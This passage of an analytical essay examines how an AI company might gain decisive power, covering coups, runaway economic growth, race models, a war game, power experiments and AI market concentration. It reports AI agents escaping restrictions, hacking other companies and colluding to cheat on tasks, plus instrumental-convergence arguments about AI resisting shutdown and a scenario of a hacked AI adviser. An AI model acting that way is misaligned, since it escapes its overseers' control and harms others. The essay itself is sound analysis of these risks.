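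None of this would immediately give anyone control of the world. In the post that introduced *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson suggests that the best strategy for world domination might be to take over the country that leads in AI, probably the United States, and continue from there. If that is right, the rest of the world relies on American courts, generals and voters to protect it, but has no say over them.

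### Outgrowing everyone else

A company might also become dominant without hacking or fighting anyone, simply by growing faster than the rest of the world for long enough. Suppose an AI company reaches 1% of world output, which no company does today, and then doubles its output every year, while everyone else's output grows by 3% a year, which is about the world's average since 1900 according to Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. After $t$ years, the ratio of the company's output to everyone else's is

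$$\frac{1}{99}\left(\frac{2}{1.03}\right)^{t}$$

The company would produce 7% of the world's output after three years, 22% after five, half after about seven, 80% after nine, and 99% after about 14.

The result depends heavily on the two growth rates:

| Company's growth per year | Everyone else's growth per year | Years until the company has half | Years until it has 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 7 | 14 |
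| 100% | 30% | 11 | 21 |
| 100% | 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 50% | 3% | 12 | 24 |
| 30% | 3% | 20 | 39 |
| 15% | 3% | 42 | 83 |

Doubling every year is at the top end of what people in the industry predict. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists forecasts of 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, 30% or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and doublings from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher. These forecasts are for whole economies, and one company could grow faster than the economy. Start-ups often double for several years running, but they start small, and this company would start with an output of about $1 trillion a year. In its sixth year it would have to add another $32 trillion, roughly a third of what the whole world produces now, which would take an enormous number of power stations, mines and factories.

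Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes what a company would need to outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then, before losing that monopoly, more physical capital (such as machines and buildings) than everyone else combined. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, far too much to buy. If the company acquired $1 trillion of robots and factories that doubled every month by building copies of themselves, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. But the essay estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do all human work. At that rate, the company would need to keep its monopoly for more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime. A later note in the essay calls faster doubling more plausible, because the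 company might first use an intelligence explosion in software to develop much better AI and then have that AI design the robots.

The assumption of 3% growth for everyone else looks too low because the company would earn its money by selling useful AI labour, which would help its customers grow too. Forethought gives the example of American AI instructing workers in Germany on how to make better robots in existing German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. If the AI helped everyone else to grow by 50% a year, the company would take 16 years to reach half of world output instead of seven. The company also can't sell more to the rest of the world than its customers there can afford. Once it had half of world output, it would have to make more and more things for its own use. That would be unusual for a business, but it might suit someone who wanted power more than profit.

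The company would also depend on its suppliers. No country, let alone a company, can make advanced chips by itself. In Forethought's example, a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third. That would be a disaster for an ordinary business, but a company whose output doubles every year would lose about 19 months of growth. Suppliers could therefore delay the company significantly, but they could stop it permanently only if it never learned to make what they sold.

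Imitation is probably a more serious obstacle. Poor countries have often grown faster than rich ones by copying existing technology, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Forethought considers this the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, because a country's businesses compete to sell their technology abroad. A single company could more easily refuse sales that would help an imitator. One reader of the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, added that ideas leak only as fast as people move and talk, so leaks wouldn't keep up if the leader's progress sped up a hundredfold. This seems right about spies and departing employees but less so about products, because a competitor with good AI of its own could quickly learn how a new robot works by taking it apart.

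Governments could slow the company by taxing it. If its growth is proportional to how much it reinvests, a tax that takes half of that money would reduce growth from 100% to 50% a year, and the company would reach half of world output in 12 years. To hold growth to 3% a year, the tax would have to take 97%. Ordinary tax rates would therefore delay the company without stopping it, though they would also give the government a lot of money to spend on rivals or defences. The paper *Position* (2026) urges governments to pass taxes on the use of AI early, before they lose the incentive to protect their citizens.

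A government could also seize the company. Three years into the calculation, the company's output would equal more than a quarter of the American economy, so governments would notice it. Its data centres and factories would have to be in some country, within reach of its police. Forethought expects such a company to lobby hard, fight competition cases in court, warn that any disruption would wreck the economy, and try to make the government dependent on its services. These tactics might delay government action by a few years. The essay concludes that a company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

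*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, offers a more formal model, though of rival economies rather than companies. It simulated a leader and a follower thousands of times under different assumptions, with the leader starting 3 to 24 months ahead. In about a fifth of the runs, the follower caught up or was on course to. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the lead and how quickly investment responded, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. This could happen even without an intelligence explosion, if widespread use of AI produced the experience needed to improve it, and better AI then spread more widely.

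Sytsma makes clear that these percentages aren't probabilities. They depend on how strong the model's feedback effects are, which nobody has measured, so Sytsma drew the strengths of the two main effects at random from between 0 and 1. If chips are plentiful and leads in technology and in the use of AI would each fade by about 20% a year without feedback, the gap keeps growing whenever the product of the two strengths exceeds 0.04, which happens in about 83% of random draws. The high share of runs with runaway leads therefore comes largely from the chosen range. The model does show that modest feedback can make a temporary lead permanent if, as it assumes, AI can fully replace human labour and works as intended.

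A leader could also make its advantage last by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought suggests that whoever was far ahead when it became possible to use the rest might take most of it, and then stay ahead even after everyone had the same technology.

### Influence over what people know

A company that could influence what people believe might need much less force or wealth to gain power over them. Coups often succeed because they appear to have succeeded already, which discourages resistance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a scenario in which most of a military's officers consult the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support. The trick would be less likely to work if officers used several advisers or phoned one another.

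In peacetime, an AI developer might gain influence by offering a service that people want. Cotra suggests that if AI becomes able to write propaganda that persuades people of almost anything, everyone may need AI to filter the information they receive. The company that ran the best filter would then decide what a large part of the public saw. It could influence people by leaving information out, with little need to persuade them.

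In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes an outcome in which the public keeps its vote and gets richer. Voters elect whichever candidate offers the most generous material benefits, while a small group of oligarchs sets foreign policy, directs investment, and shapes what people read and believe. It would be hard to tell when a society had reached this point, since rich people and newspaper owners have always had disproportionate influence on politics. A sensible test might be whether the public could still remove the oligarchs if it found out what they were doing.

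The EuroSafeAI post cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert canvassers. Controlling what a country believes is harder than winning an argument in a single conversation, because people also talk to friends, read newspapers and use other companies' chatbots, which may argue the opposite. If one company's AI were so much better that almost everyone used it, much of this protection would disappear. Journalists could still test the AI for bias by asking it the same questions from many accounts, though this would work less well if it tailored its answers to each person.

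If a company could become too strong to stop within a year, it would only have to delay one government decision for that long. It could do this with lawyers, friendly politicians and a reasonable-sounding request for further study, and may not need to control public opinion.

### What the forecasts rest on

In estimates published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, nonplus divides the 23% chance of control by fewer than 25 people among several routes. More than half of it comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 percentage points.

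These figures assume that superintelligence will arrive this century and that it will be obedient. Someone who thinks it has an 80% chance of arriving, and a 50% chance of being obedient if it does, should reduce the 23% to about 9% and the 8% to about 3%. The limit of 25 people also excludes a world run by the 200 largest shareholders of one company, which most people would probably find about as bad.

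The main obstacle to a company's leaders seizing power is their own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The government doesn't need better AI to do this if it acts while the company still depends on buildings, power lines and staff that the police can reach. A head of government who wants to seize power already has many of those means. One reader of Cotra's essay on whether a company could overpower nations thought that governments would more likely nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, and then dictate how the AI behaves. Nationalisation would stop the company's leaders, but it would give their advantage to a head of government who also has an army.

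The obstacle is weaker if the government can't see what the company is doing. Officials can observe its factories, but they may not know how good its unreleased models are. They also have to agree that the company is dangerous while it is still supplying them with useful services and paying a lot of tax. The 8% is therefore partly a judgement about how alert and united a government would be in a situation no government has faced.

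These numbers have wide ranges, and even the simple model that nonplus combines with the gut estimates relies on more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into steps can expose a bad assumption, but it also magnifies small differences in judgement. If a route has five steps that each have a 60% chance of success, its overall chance is about 8%. At 70% per step, the overall chance is 17%, and at 50% it's 3%. Two careful people could easily disagree by that much about every step. The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the numbers, since it rests on the fact that presidents have armies, unlike chief executives.

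### If the AI does not obey

All of these routes require AI that does what the person seeking power wants. If Bensinger and colleagues are right about misaligned superintelligence, a chief executive who used it to take over a country would not keep control for long. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) similarly argues that AI agents might undermine a dictator who relies on them, because they lack the emotions that make people loyal or afraid of punishment. It adds that the regime would also have to deal with a growing number of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI. But a ruler only needs AI agents to obey reliably, and their lack of emotion could also help the ruler, since they would feel no pity for protesters.

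AI agents were not reliably obedient in 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that agents at OpenAI began escaping their restrictions in May, got onto the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. Anyone who had tried to use such agents in a coup would have had trouble keeping the plan secret, let alone controlling the outcome.

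The fear of being betrayed by an AI protects the public from a coup only if the AI's disobedience is obvious. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that if the AI seems loyal but isn't, a coup might go ahead and even succeed for a while, until the AI takes power for itself. The people most willing to attempt a coup would also tend to be those least worried about betrayal. Doubts about alignment are therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a human dictatorship would last than to doubt that someone would attempt one.

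## Why an organisation with such power would seek more

According to premise 3, most organisations that could overpower their rivals would use their power to gain more, rather than, for example, selling their AI at a fair price, letting competitors catch up and spending the profits on medical research. There are five main reasons to expect this, and most of them would apply even if power never changed anyone's character.

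### More resources help with almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, protect themselves and resist changes to their goals. Bostrom later developed the argument, which researchers now call instrumental convergence. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both use more computers, and neither can pursue its goal if somebody switches it off.

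Most of the reasons a machine might seek power also apply to organisations. Whether a company wants to cure cancer, enrich its shareholders or protect democracy, it could do more with extra chips, money and political influence. It would also do worse if a competitor or regulator shut it down.

But organisations often don't seek more power. A village choir doesn't try to absorb the choir in the next village, and many family firms stay small for generations because their owners are content. The people in an organisation disagree, get tired and want to go home, so it rarely pursues any goal as far as it could. Seeking power also makes enemies, and it often costs more than buying what the organisation needs.

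AI developers have more ambitious goals than choirs, though. A company that believes its work will shape the future of humanity might place great value on raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. Organisations that achieve a limited goal also tend to find a new one. After vaccines brought polio under control in the United States, the American charity founded to fight it turned to birth defects. And paying for things is easier than taking them mainly when their owners can fight back, which few could do against a company with a decisive lead.

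The argument therefore gives a company strong reasons to secure chips, energy and protection from attack, but much weaker reasons to dominate people who don't threaten it and own nothing it needs.

### Investors want a return

Frontier developers need outside funding. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) doubted that AI start-ups could keep competing for chips without larger partners, such as Microsoft (for OpenAI) or Alphabet and Amazon (for Anthropic).

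Suppose five developers have an equal chance of winning a race, and investors put $100 billion into each of them for five years. The investors want an average return of 10% a year and expect the four losers to end up worthless. In billions of dollars, the winner must then be worth

$$5 \times 100 \times 1.1^{5} \approx 805$$

If only one of five AI companies succeeds, investors would need it to return about eight times what they put into it, to make up for the money they lost on the other four. The figure would be lower in practice because the losing companies would probably keep some value. A company under this pressure would find it hard to sell its AI at close to cost.

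Investors may lose their influence when it would matter most, because a company with a decisive lead could pay for its own chips. Many large investors also own shares in several AI developers and in the businesses that buy AI, so they would lose money if one developer ruined the rest. They might well prefer a steady profit to a confrontation with a government that could seize the company.

Executives and staff usually own shares, so they would want profits even without pressure from outside investors. Some developers have legal structures meant to limit the influence of profit, but even they have to raise money to gain a decisive lead. By the time such a company no longer needs investors, it may have spent years hiring people and signing contracts to maximise its income. Investors' demands are a better reason to expect high prices than to expect political domination, which might do nothing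 for shareholders.

### Each competitor fears the others

People who don't want power may still want to keep it from others. If a company's leaders expect a rival to misuse a decisive lead, they have a reason to gain that lead first, and the rival may think the same about them. This creates race dynamics, in which competitors move faster and take more risks because they fear losing to one another.

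*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI, which succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. If $\mu$ is large, teams differ a lot in capability, so skimping on safety has less effect on who wins.

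A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and $1 - e$ if another team's AI succeeds. The number $e$, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an $e$ of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an $e$ of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. Suppose there are two teams, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both have chosen safety $s$. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than losing, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But it was already going to win half the time, and in those cases it has added $\varepsilon$ to the risk of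 disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/2$. At the equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

$$s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

unless this comes to more than 1, in which case both teams choose complete safety.

If $\mu$ and $e$ are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of ½, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. They don't, because either team could then do better by being slightly less careful than the other.

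In this model, better information makes disaster more likely. Suppose each team finds out its own capability. With the same values of $\mu$ and $e$, each team's safety level is then half its capability. Even a team at the top of the range chooses only ½, as before, and weaker teams choose less because they must take more risk to have a chance of winning. The risk of disaster rises to 67%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead, so it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead. The average lead is a third, so the risk is again 67%.

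The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for some other cases:

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Range of capability $\mu$ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Halving the enmity between two teams makes the race completely safe if they know nothing about their capabilities, but leaves a lot of risk if they know how they compare. Extra teams usually increase the risk. The exception is a race where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

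The result about information is a poor argument for secrecy in real life, because teams in the model can't use what they know to negotiate or to check that others are keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust agreements need. The model also assumes that a less careful team is always faster. A reader in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety to be effective in the real world at all. That seems right about faults customers would notice, such as an AI that deletes their files, but less so about dangers that appear only after the race is over.

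A bigger problem for premise 3 is that the model ends when one team wins. It explains why companies might race recklessly, but not why the winner would go on to dominate anyone. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since a team with a large enough lead takes full precautions. A company that raced only out of fear would have no reason to continue once it was safe.

A leader can rarely be sure it is safe. A spy may have copied its model without its knowledge, or a rival may be a few months from catching up. If the leader expects to lose its advantage soon, it has to use it now or not at all, and it can secure itself permanently only by making sure that nobody else can catch up. Its rivals can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack while they still can, which gives the leader a reason to strike first.

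### A race with cards and dice

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, offers some evidence about how people behave under this kind of pressure. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort before knowing the others' choices, and it can keep its own choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

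Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams of all kinds tried to accumulate researchers, chips and data. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often ignored it themselves until the very end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns. No team took it, although many players worked in AI or were training to. Some players agreed to pause development at an earlier stage, and their games tended to end better.

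Being second also made players aggressive. In quite a few games, the runner-up, usually a government allied with a company, launched an attack to stop the front-runner from deploying its AI. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly, but usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement.

Several teams often reached the most advanced AI together on the last turn, but one of them could still have had a decisive lead. The American team faces a presidential election every two turns, so a turn represents two years, and two teams that finish on the same turn could be 18 months apart. If AI were improving very quickly by then, that could be more than enough for a decisive lead.

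The game's rules also explain some of the other results. Teams can win by building up political, military or cyber power, so it isn't surprising that they hoard it. The designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments act early. The refusals to wait are more informative, because the facilitator reminded players that they had a choice. But the players knew that a bad roll of the dice wouldn't kill anyone, and waiting would have been a dull way to end an afternoon-long game.

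The findings also rest on the recollections of the three facilitators, who helped design the game, ran it, discussed it with one another and then wrote the paper. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so their reports that something happened "often" are impressions rather than counts. Most players came from groups already interested in AI and its risks, and they may have been acting out what they had read about how AI companies behave.

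The designers have since added a set of policies that governments can adopt, but their analysis excludes games played with this change. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*) that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The games provide much less evidence about what a company would do after it had won. Players often rejected the idea that a single company could become rich enough to control the future, and play usually stopped when somebody deployed the most advanced AI.

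### Competition favours people who want to win

Races also affect who ends up in charge. Suppose that one in ten ambitious people is ruthless enough to do almost anything to win, and that ruthless people are three times as likely as the others to get through each of three stages: reaching the top of a company, raising enough money, and outlasting competitors. The ratio of ruthless people to others would rise from 1 to 9 at the start to 27 to 9 among those who get through all three stages. Three quarters of the people left would be ruthless, even if nobody had become more ruthless along the way.

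Competition can select companies in a similar way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe how a concentration of talented researchers at DeepMind led to breakthroughs that made other talented researchers want to work there. A company that holds back a model for safety may lose such researchers to a rival that doesn't, and then find it harder to catch up.

Selection could also work against ruthless developers, because researchers, customers and officials have reasons to avoid companies that they expect to cheat them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and luck may have mattered more than character in determining which ones survived. Someone could be desperate to build superintelligence first and yet have no interest in running other people's lives.

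But trustworthiness benefits a company only if other people can recognise it and can choose a competitor. Until then, a company can get some of the benefit by talking about safety convincingly, as companies did in Intelligence Rising. A decisive lead would remove the pressure to be either trustworthy or ruthless, but the people whom competition had selected would still be in charge. They might also face more ambitious challengers inside the company, since leading it would now bring much more power. An ambitious colleague could then displace a founder who didn't want that power.

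### What holding power does to people

Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt". This is hard to test by watching real leaders, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek power in the first place. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving power to people at random.

In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers on a simulated task. He told half of the students that they could award raises, deduct pay and transfer workers, and gave the others no such powers. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?*", recounts that the students with powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence their workers. The others relied on persuasion every time, but they had no other means of influence. More interestingly, the students with powers rated their workers lower, and only 35% of them wanted to meet their worker for a coffee,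 compared with 79% of the others.

MacLellan found no published replication and ran a small one as an undergraduate thesis. Supervisors with powers used them in only one of 16 attempts. The pilot was far too small to overturn the original result, but the original study was small too, and norms about how to treat subordinates may have changed in 40 years.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments with real money. In the first, 162 business students in Switzerland became leaders at random and decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, who were other students in the room. A leader could accept a default division, give up a little so that followers got more, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Leaders had either one follower or three, and some had a fourth option of taking 150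 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 180. The table gives the estimated probability that a leader took extra points.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each. Beforehand, the students were asked what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% said to take extra points. The researchers told everyone this result. They later gave 72 of the leaders two more followers, and then the 150-point option. Among leaders who had said that a responsible leader wouldn't take extra points, 81% of those who gained power took them at least once in the last ten rounds, compared with 53% of the others. Leaders who scored higher on a test of honesty started out less selfish, but this didn't protect them from the effect of power. The effect was more than twice as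 strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone.

The choices on offer, rather than power, may explain some of this. Taking 50 points cost a single follower 60, but it cost three followers only 20 each, so leaders with more followers may have felt they were doing less harm, as Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge. The fourth option also tripled what a leader could gain, and people may give in to a larger temptation even if power has not changed them.

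*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same method with 177 student leaders and confirmed only part of the result. Leaders with more options again behaved more selfishly. Leaders with more followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, but there was only suggestive evidence that this made them more selfish. The clearer effect came from giving leaders more options, which also increased the temptation.

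Power may affect people differently depending on what they care about. In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment. They found that feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality was a weak part of their self-image, and less selfish if it was a strong part. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* gives figures for the experiment. Students could each take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their odds in a $100 lottery, but the organisers would cancel it if they took too many. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students prompted to feel powerful, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5.

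The apparent conflict with the finding that honesty didn't protect leaders may arise because the studies tested different traits (honesty and moral identity) and different kinds of power (controlling other people's pay and feeling powerful for a few minutes).

We can't infer from these experiments how much power would change the head of an AI company. Unlike a student taking a few extra dollars from an anonymous stranger, an executive has a reputation to protect, answers to a board and makes decisions with colleagues who may object. Business students may also be more self-interested than most people, though executives may be as well. The experiments measured whether people took money, and none let a leader use power to get more power, which is the subject of premise 3.

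The Swiss experiments are still informative about one part of the argument, because their leaders could not lose their position or be punished. Executives normally face both risks, but a decisive lead would remove them on a much larger scale. Even among the least powerful leaders in the experiments, 39% left the group worse off to enrich themselves. In the second experiment, many of those who did this had just said that a responsible leader wouldn't. It would therefore be unwise to rely on what a company's leaders sincerely promise before they have power, even if power changes nobody and only gives people new opportunities.

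### A developer with a mission

A company founded to make AI safe or to benefit humanity might well resist its investors better than others do, but more resources would help its mission as much as they would help anyone's profits. It may also have more to fear from losing, because founders who start a company out of distrust for the existing ones believe, more or less by definition, that a rival's victory would be very bad. In the race model, they have an enmity close to 1 and cut corners as much as a team that hates its rivals for selfish reasons. They can also tell themselves that taking power is their duty, which an executive who only wanted to be rich would find harder to believe.

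A shared mission might still make people behave better with power. In *When those who know do share*, 185 people decided how much useful private information to reveal. Without a special goal, people with high power shared 1.37 pieces on average and people with low power shared 1.71. When the researchers gave them a group goal, both averaged 2.06. A company with a strong moral culture might benefit similarly, as long as its staff saw the rest of humanity as part of the group. If they saw only the company that way, the same loyalty could make them more willing to act against everyone else.

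Once a lead was secure, several of the pressures to seek power would weaken. The company would no longer need investors, would have little to fear from rivals, and could be less ruthless without falling behind. But it could still use more resources, and its leaders would have to resist being changed by more power than anyone has ever had. So the case that a company would keep seeking power after it had won rests mainly on an abstract argument about goals and on experiments with students. That evidence is weaker than the evidence for reckless behaviour during a race.

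This matters less if the company does most of the damage before it feels secure. A company that cut off its competitors' chip supply out of fear would no longer need to once they were far behind, but its leaders would still have to decide to let them catch up. That would mean giving up a safe position for a risky one, and they could always find a reason to wait another year.

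## Using AI to dominate a market

A company dominates a market when it can raise its prices, or let its product get worse, without losing many customers. It can become dominant by offering something better or cheaper than anyone else, or by shutting competitors out, for example by buying them, tying up their suppliers, or selling them something they need on worse terms than it gives itself. Competition law generally allows the first method and restricts the second, because customers who chose a better product can leave when an even better one appears.

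An AI developer could easily supply other businesses and compete with them at the same time. Many businesses build their products on models they rent from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which also sell products of their own. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a dominant AI provider that can gain by giving such businesses worse technical or contractual terms than its own services get, even without cutting prices to drive them out. Outsiders might mistake this for ordinary variation in service quality. The paper assumes a single dominant provider, but in April 2026 three large ones were competing for business customers, so a business that got poor service from one could try another.

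### Standard Oil

Standard Oil won its market in both ways. It refined about a tenth of America's oil when John D. Rockefeller founded it in 1870, and about nine tenths by 1880. Its refineries were large and efficient, and the price of kerosene for lamps fell by about two thirds between 1870 and 1885. Standard also had help from the railways. In 1872 it joined a secret scheme in which the railways would charge every refiner more, give members a discount, and pay them part of what their competitors spent on shipping. Public anger ended the scheme before any oil was shipped under it, but by then Standard had bought 22 of its 26 competitors in Cleveland.

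Economists still disagree about how much of this was unfair. John McGee reviewed the trial record in 1958 and found little evidence for the popular story that Standard sold at a loss to bankrupt its rivals. He argued that buying them was cheaper. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard policed a cartel among the railways, and that the railways rewarded it with lower rates than its rivals paid. Kerosene prices fell throughout this period, so falling prices don't prove that a company is competing fairly.

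The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34. The breakup changed little at first because shareholders received shares in every successor, so the same people owned all of them, and many successors sold in separate regions and took years to start competing. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 64% before the breakup, largely because new companies had reached newly discovered oil in Texas and elsewhere.

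This history fits the idea that powerful organisations seek more power, since Standard bought oil fields when it already had 90% of refining. But people remember Standard because it dominated, so it can't show what most companies would do. The comparison with AI also fails in several ways. A good model can help build its successor, whereas refining a lot of oil doesn't make the next refinery much better. An AI developer can also use its own product, while kerosene was worthless to Standard unless somebody bought it. And the court case took almost five years, during which AI time horizons would double more than 16 times at the pace of November 2026. Breaking up an AI company might restore competition faster in one respect, because a court could give two companies copies of the same model, which it can't do with a refinery.

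### Why there might be few sellers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) examines whether the market for AI models will end up with one or a few sellers. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but the developer can copy it for almost nothing and run it fairly cheaply. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread the cost of training over many industries. A company with more customers therefore has lower costs per customer.

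The number of developers that a market can support depends on how fast it grows compared with the cost of competing in it. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six developers of equal size. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year and the $60 billion only doubles, the market can support four developers after one year and fewer than two after three. Spending on computing for frontier training had been roughly tripling each year. If the market grows faster than the cost, it can support more developers. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster.

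A new company also needs chips, and in early 2024 Nvidia had about 98% of the market for the processors used in AI data centres. Newcomers have to pay extra to lure researchers away from the leading developers. Developers can learn from how people use their products, which could help the most popular product improve fastest. Korinek and Vipra thought that this usage data was not the main source of improvement. They also thought that AI models have much weaker network effects than social media, since a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. They worried more that using AI to improve AI could lead to a monopoly.

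AI might also remove a limit on the size of companies. Large firms are hard to run because information gets lost on its way up to managers and departments pursue their own interests. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that firms could keep growing if AI agents coordinate better than people do, but adds that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power.

A financial crash could have a similar effect. Many internet platforms lost money for years until only a few were left, and those earned monopoly profits. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those in the railway industry could let the dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

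### The case against a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two could. If $C(Q)$ is the cost of producing a quantity $Q$, this means that

$$C(Q_1+Q_2) < C(Q_1)+C(Q_2)$$

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that the cost of training a second model is too small, relative to the market, to make AI a natural monopoly. They cite estimates of about $1 billion to train GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion to serve ChatGPT's users, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On these figures, repeating the $1 billion would waste some money but wouldn't keep a second company out. The comparison is a little generous to their argument, because one training run is only part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

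Goldstein and Salib's other main argument is that catching up with the leader costs much less than leading. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million, not counting the research that made this possible. A leader can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no cheap follower can do yet, and Goldstein and Salib expect such tasks to remain few.

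By one estimate, training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a six-month-old model still costs about 60% of what the original did, and matching an 18-month-old model costs about a fifth. More efficient training alone therefore doesn't make it cheap to stay six months behind. But performance rises slowly with computing power, so a follower can save a great deal by accepting a slightly weaker model. This works well if customers barely notice the difference, and less well if progress is so fast that a model slightly behind the leader can't do the job.

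So far the market has mostly behaved as Goldstein and Salib would predict. In September 2023, the first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. Google looked like the obvious future monopolist in 2017 because it had the key invention, the money and the computers, but two start-ups overtook it. In 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (word fragments) for its model o3, then $1.25 for GPT-5, which was better.

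Market shares depend heavily on what one counts. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the industry's supply chain, gives frontier developers a score of about 490 for 2025, roughly what 20 firms of equal size would score. The three largest cloud companies, which rent out the computers, had 63% of their market. On OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the traffic in July 2026 and American developers had 33%. But OpenRouter's users can easily switch models and often care about price, while most of the more than 900 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in February 2026 probably never compare models.

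Ramez Naam spent 13 years at Microsoft and saw how hard it was for customers to leave an operating system once all their software depended on it. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that AI models don't lock users in this way and that switching costs can stay close to zero. Competition between several closed developers already "erodes the possibility of monopoly", Naam says, and open-weight models erode it further. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer can't take it back or raise its price.

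*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly predicts that the market will resemble the electricity grid, with several providers and prices close to cost. The comparison is odd, because power stations compete but the wires between them are a natural monopoly, which governments usually regulate or own. Switching providers may also get harder once an AI agent has years of a company's records and runs half its operations. Still, Naam, Goldstein and Salib seem right about the market as it was in 2026, though their arguments assume that the leader keeps selling its best model.

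### When a developer stops selling its best model

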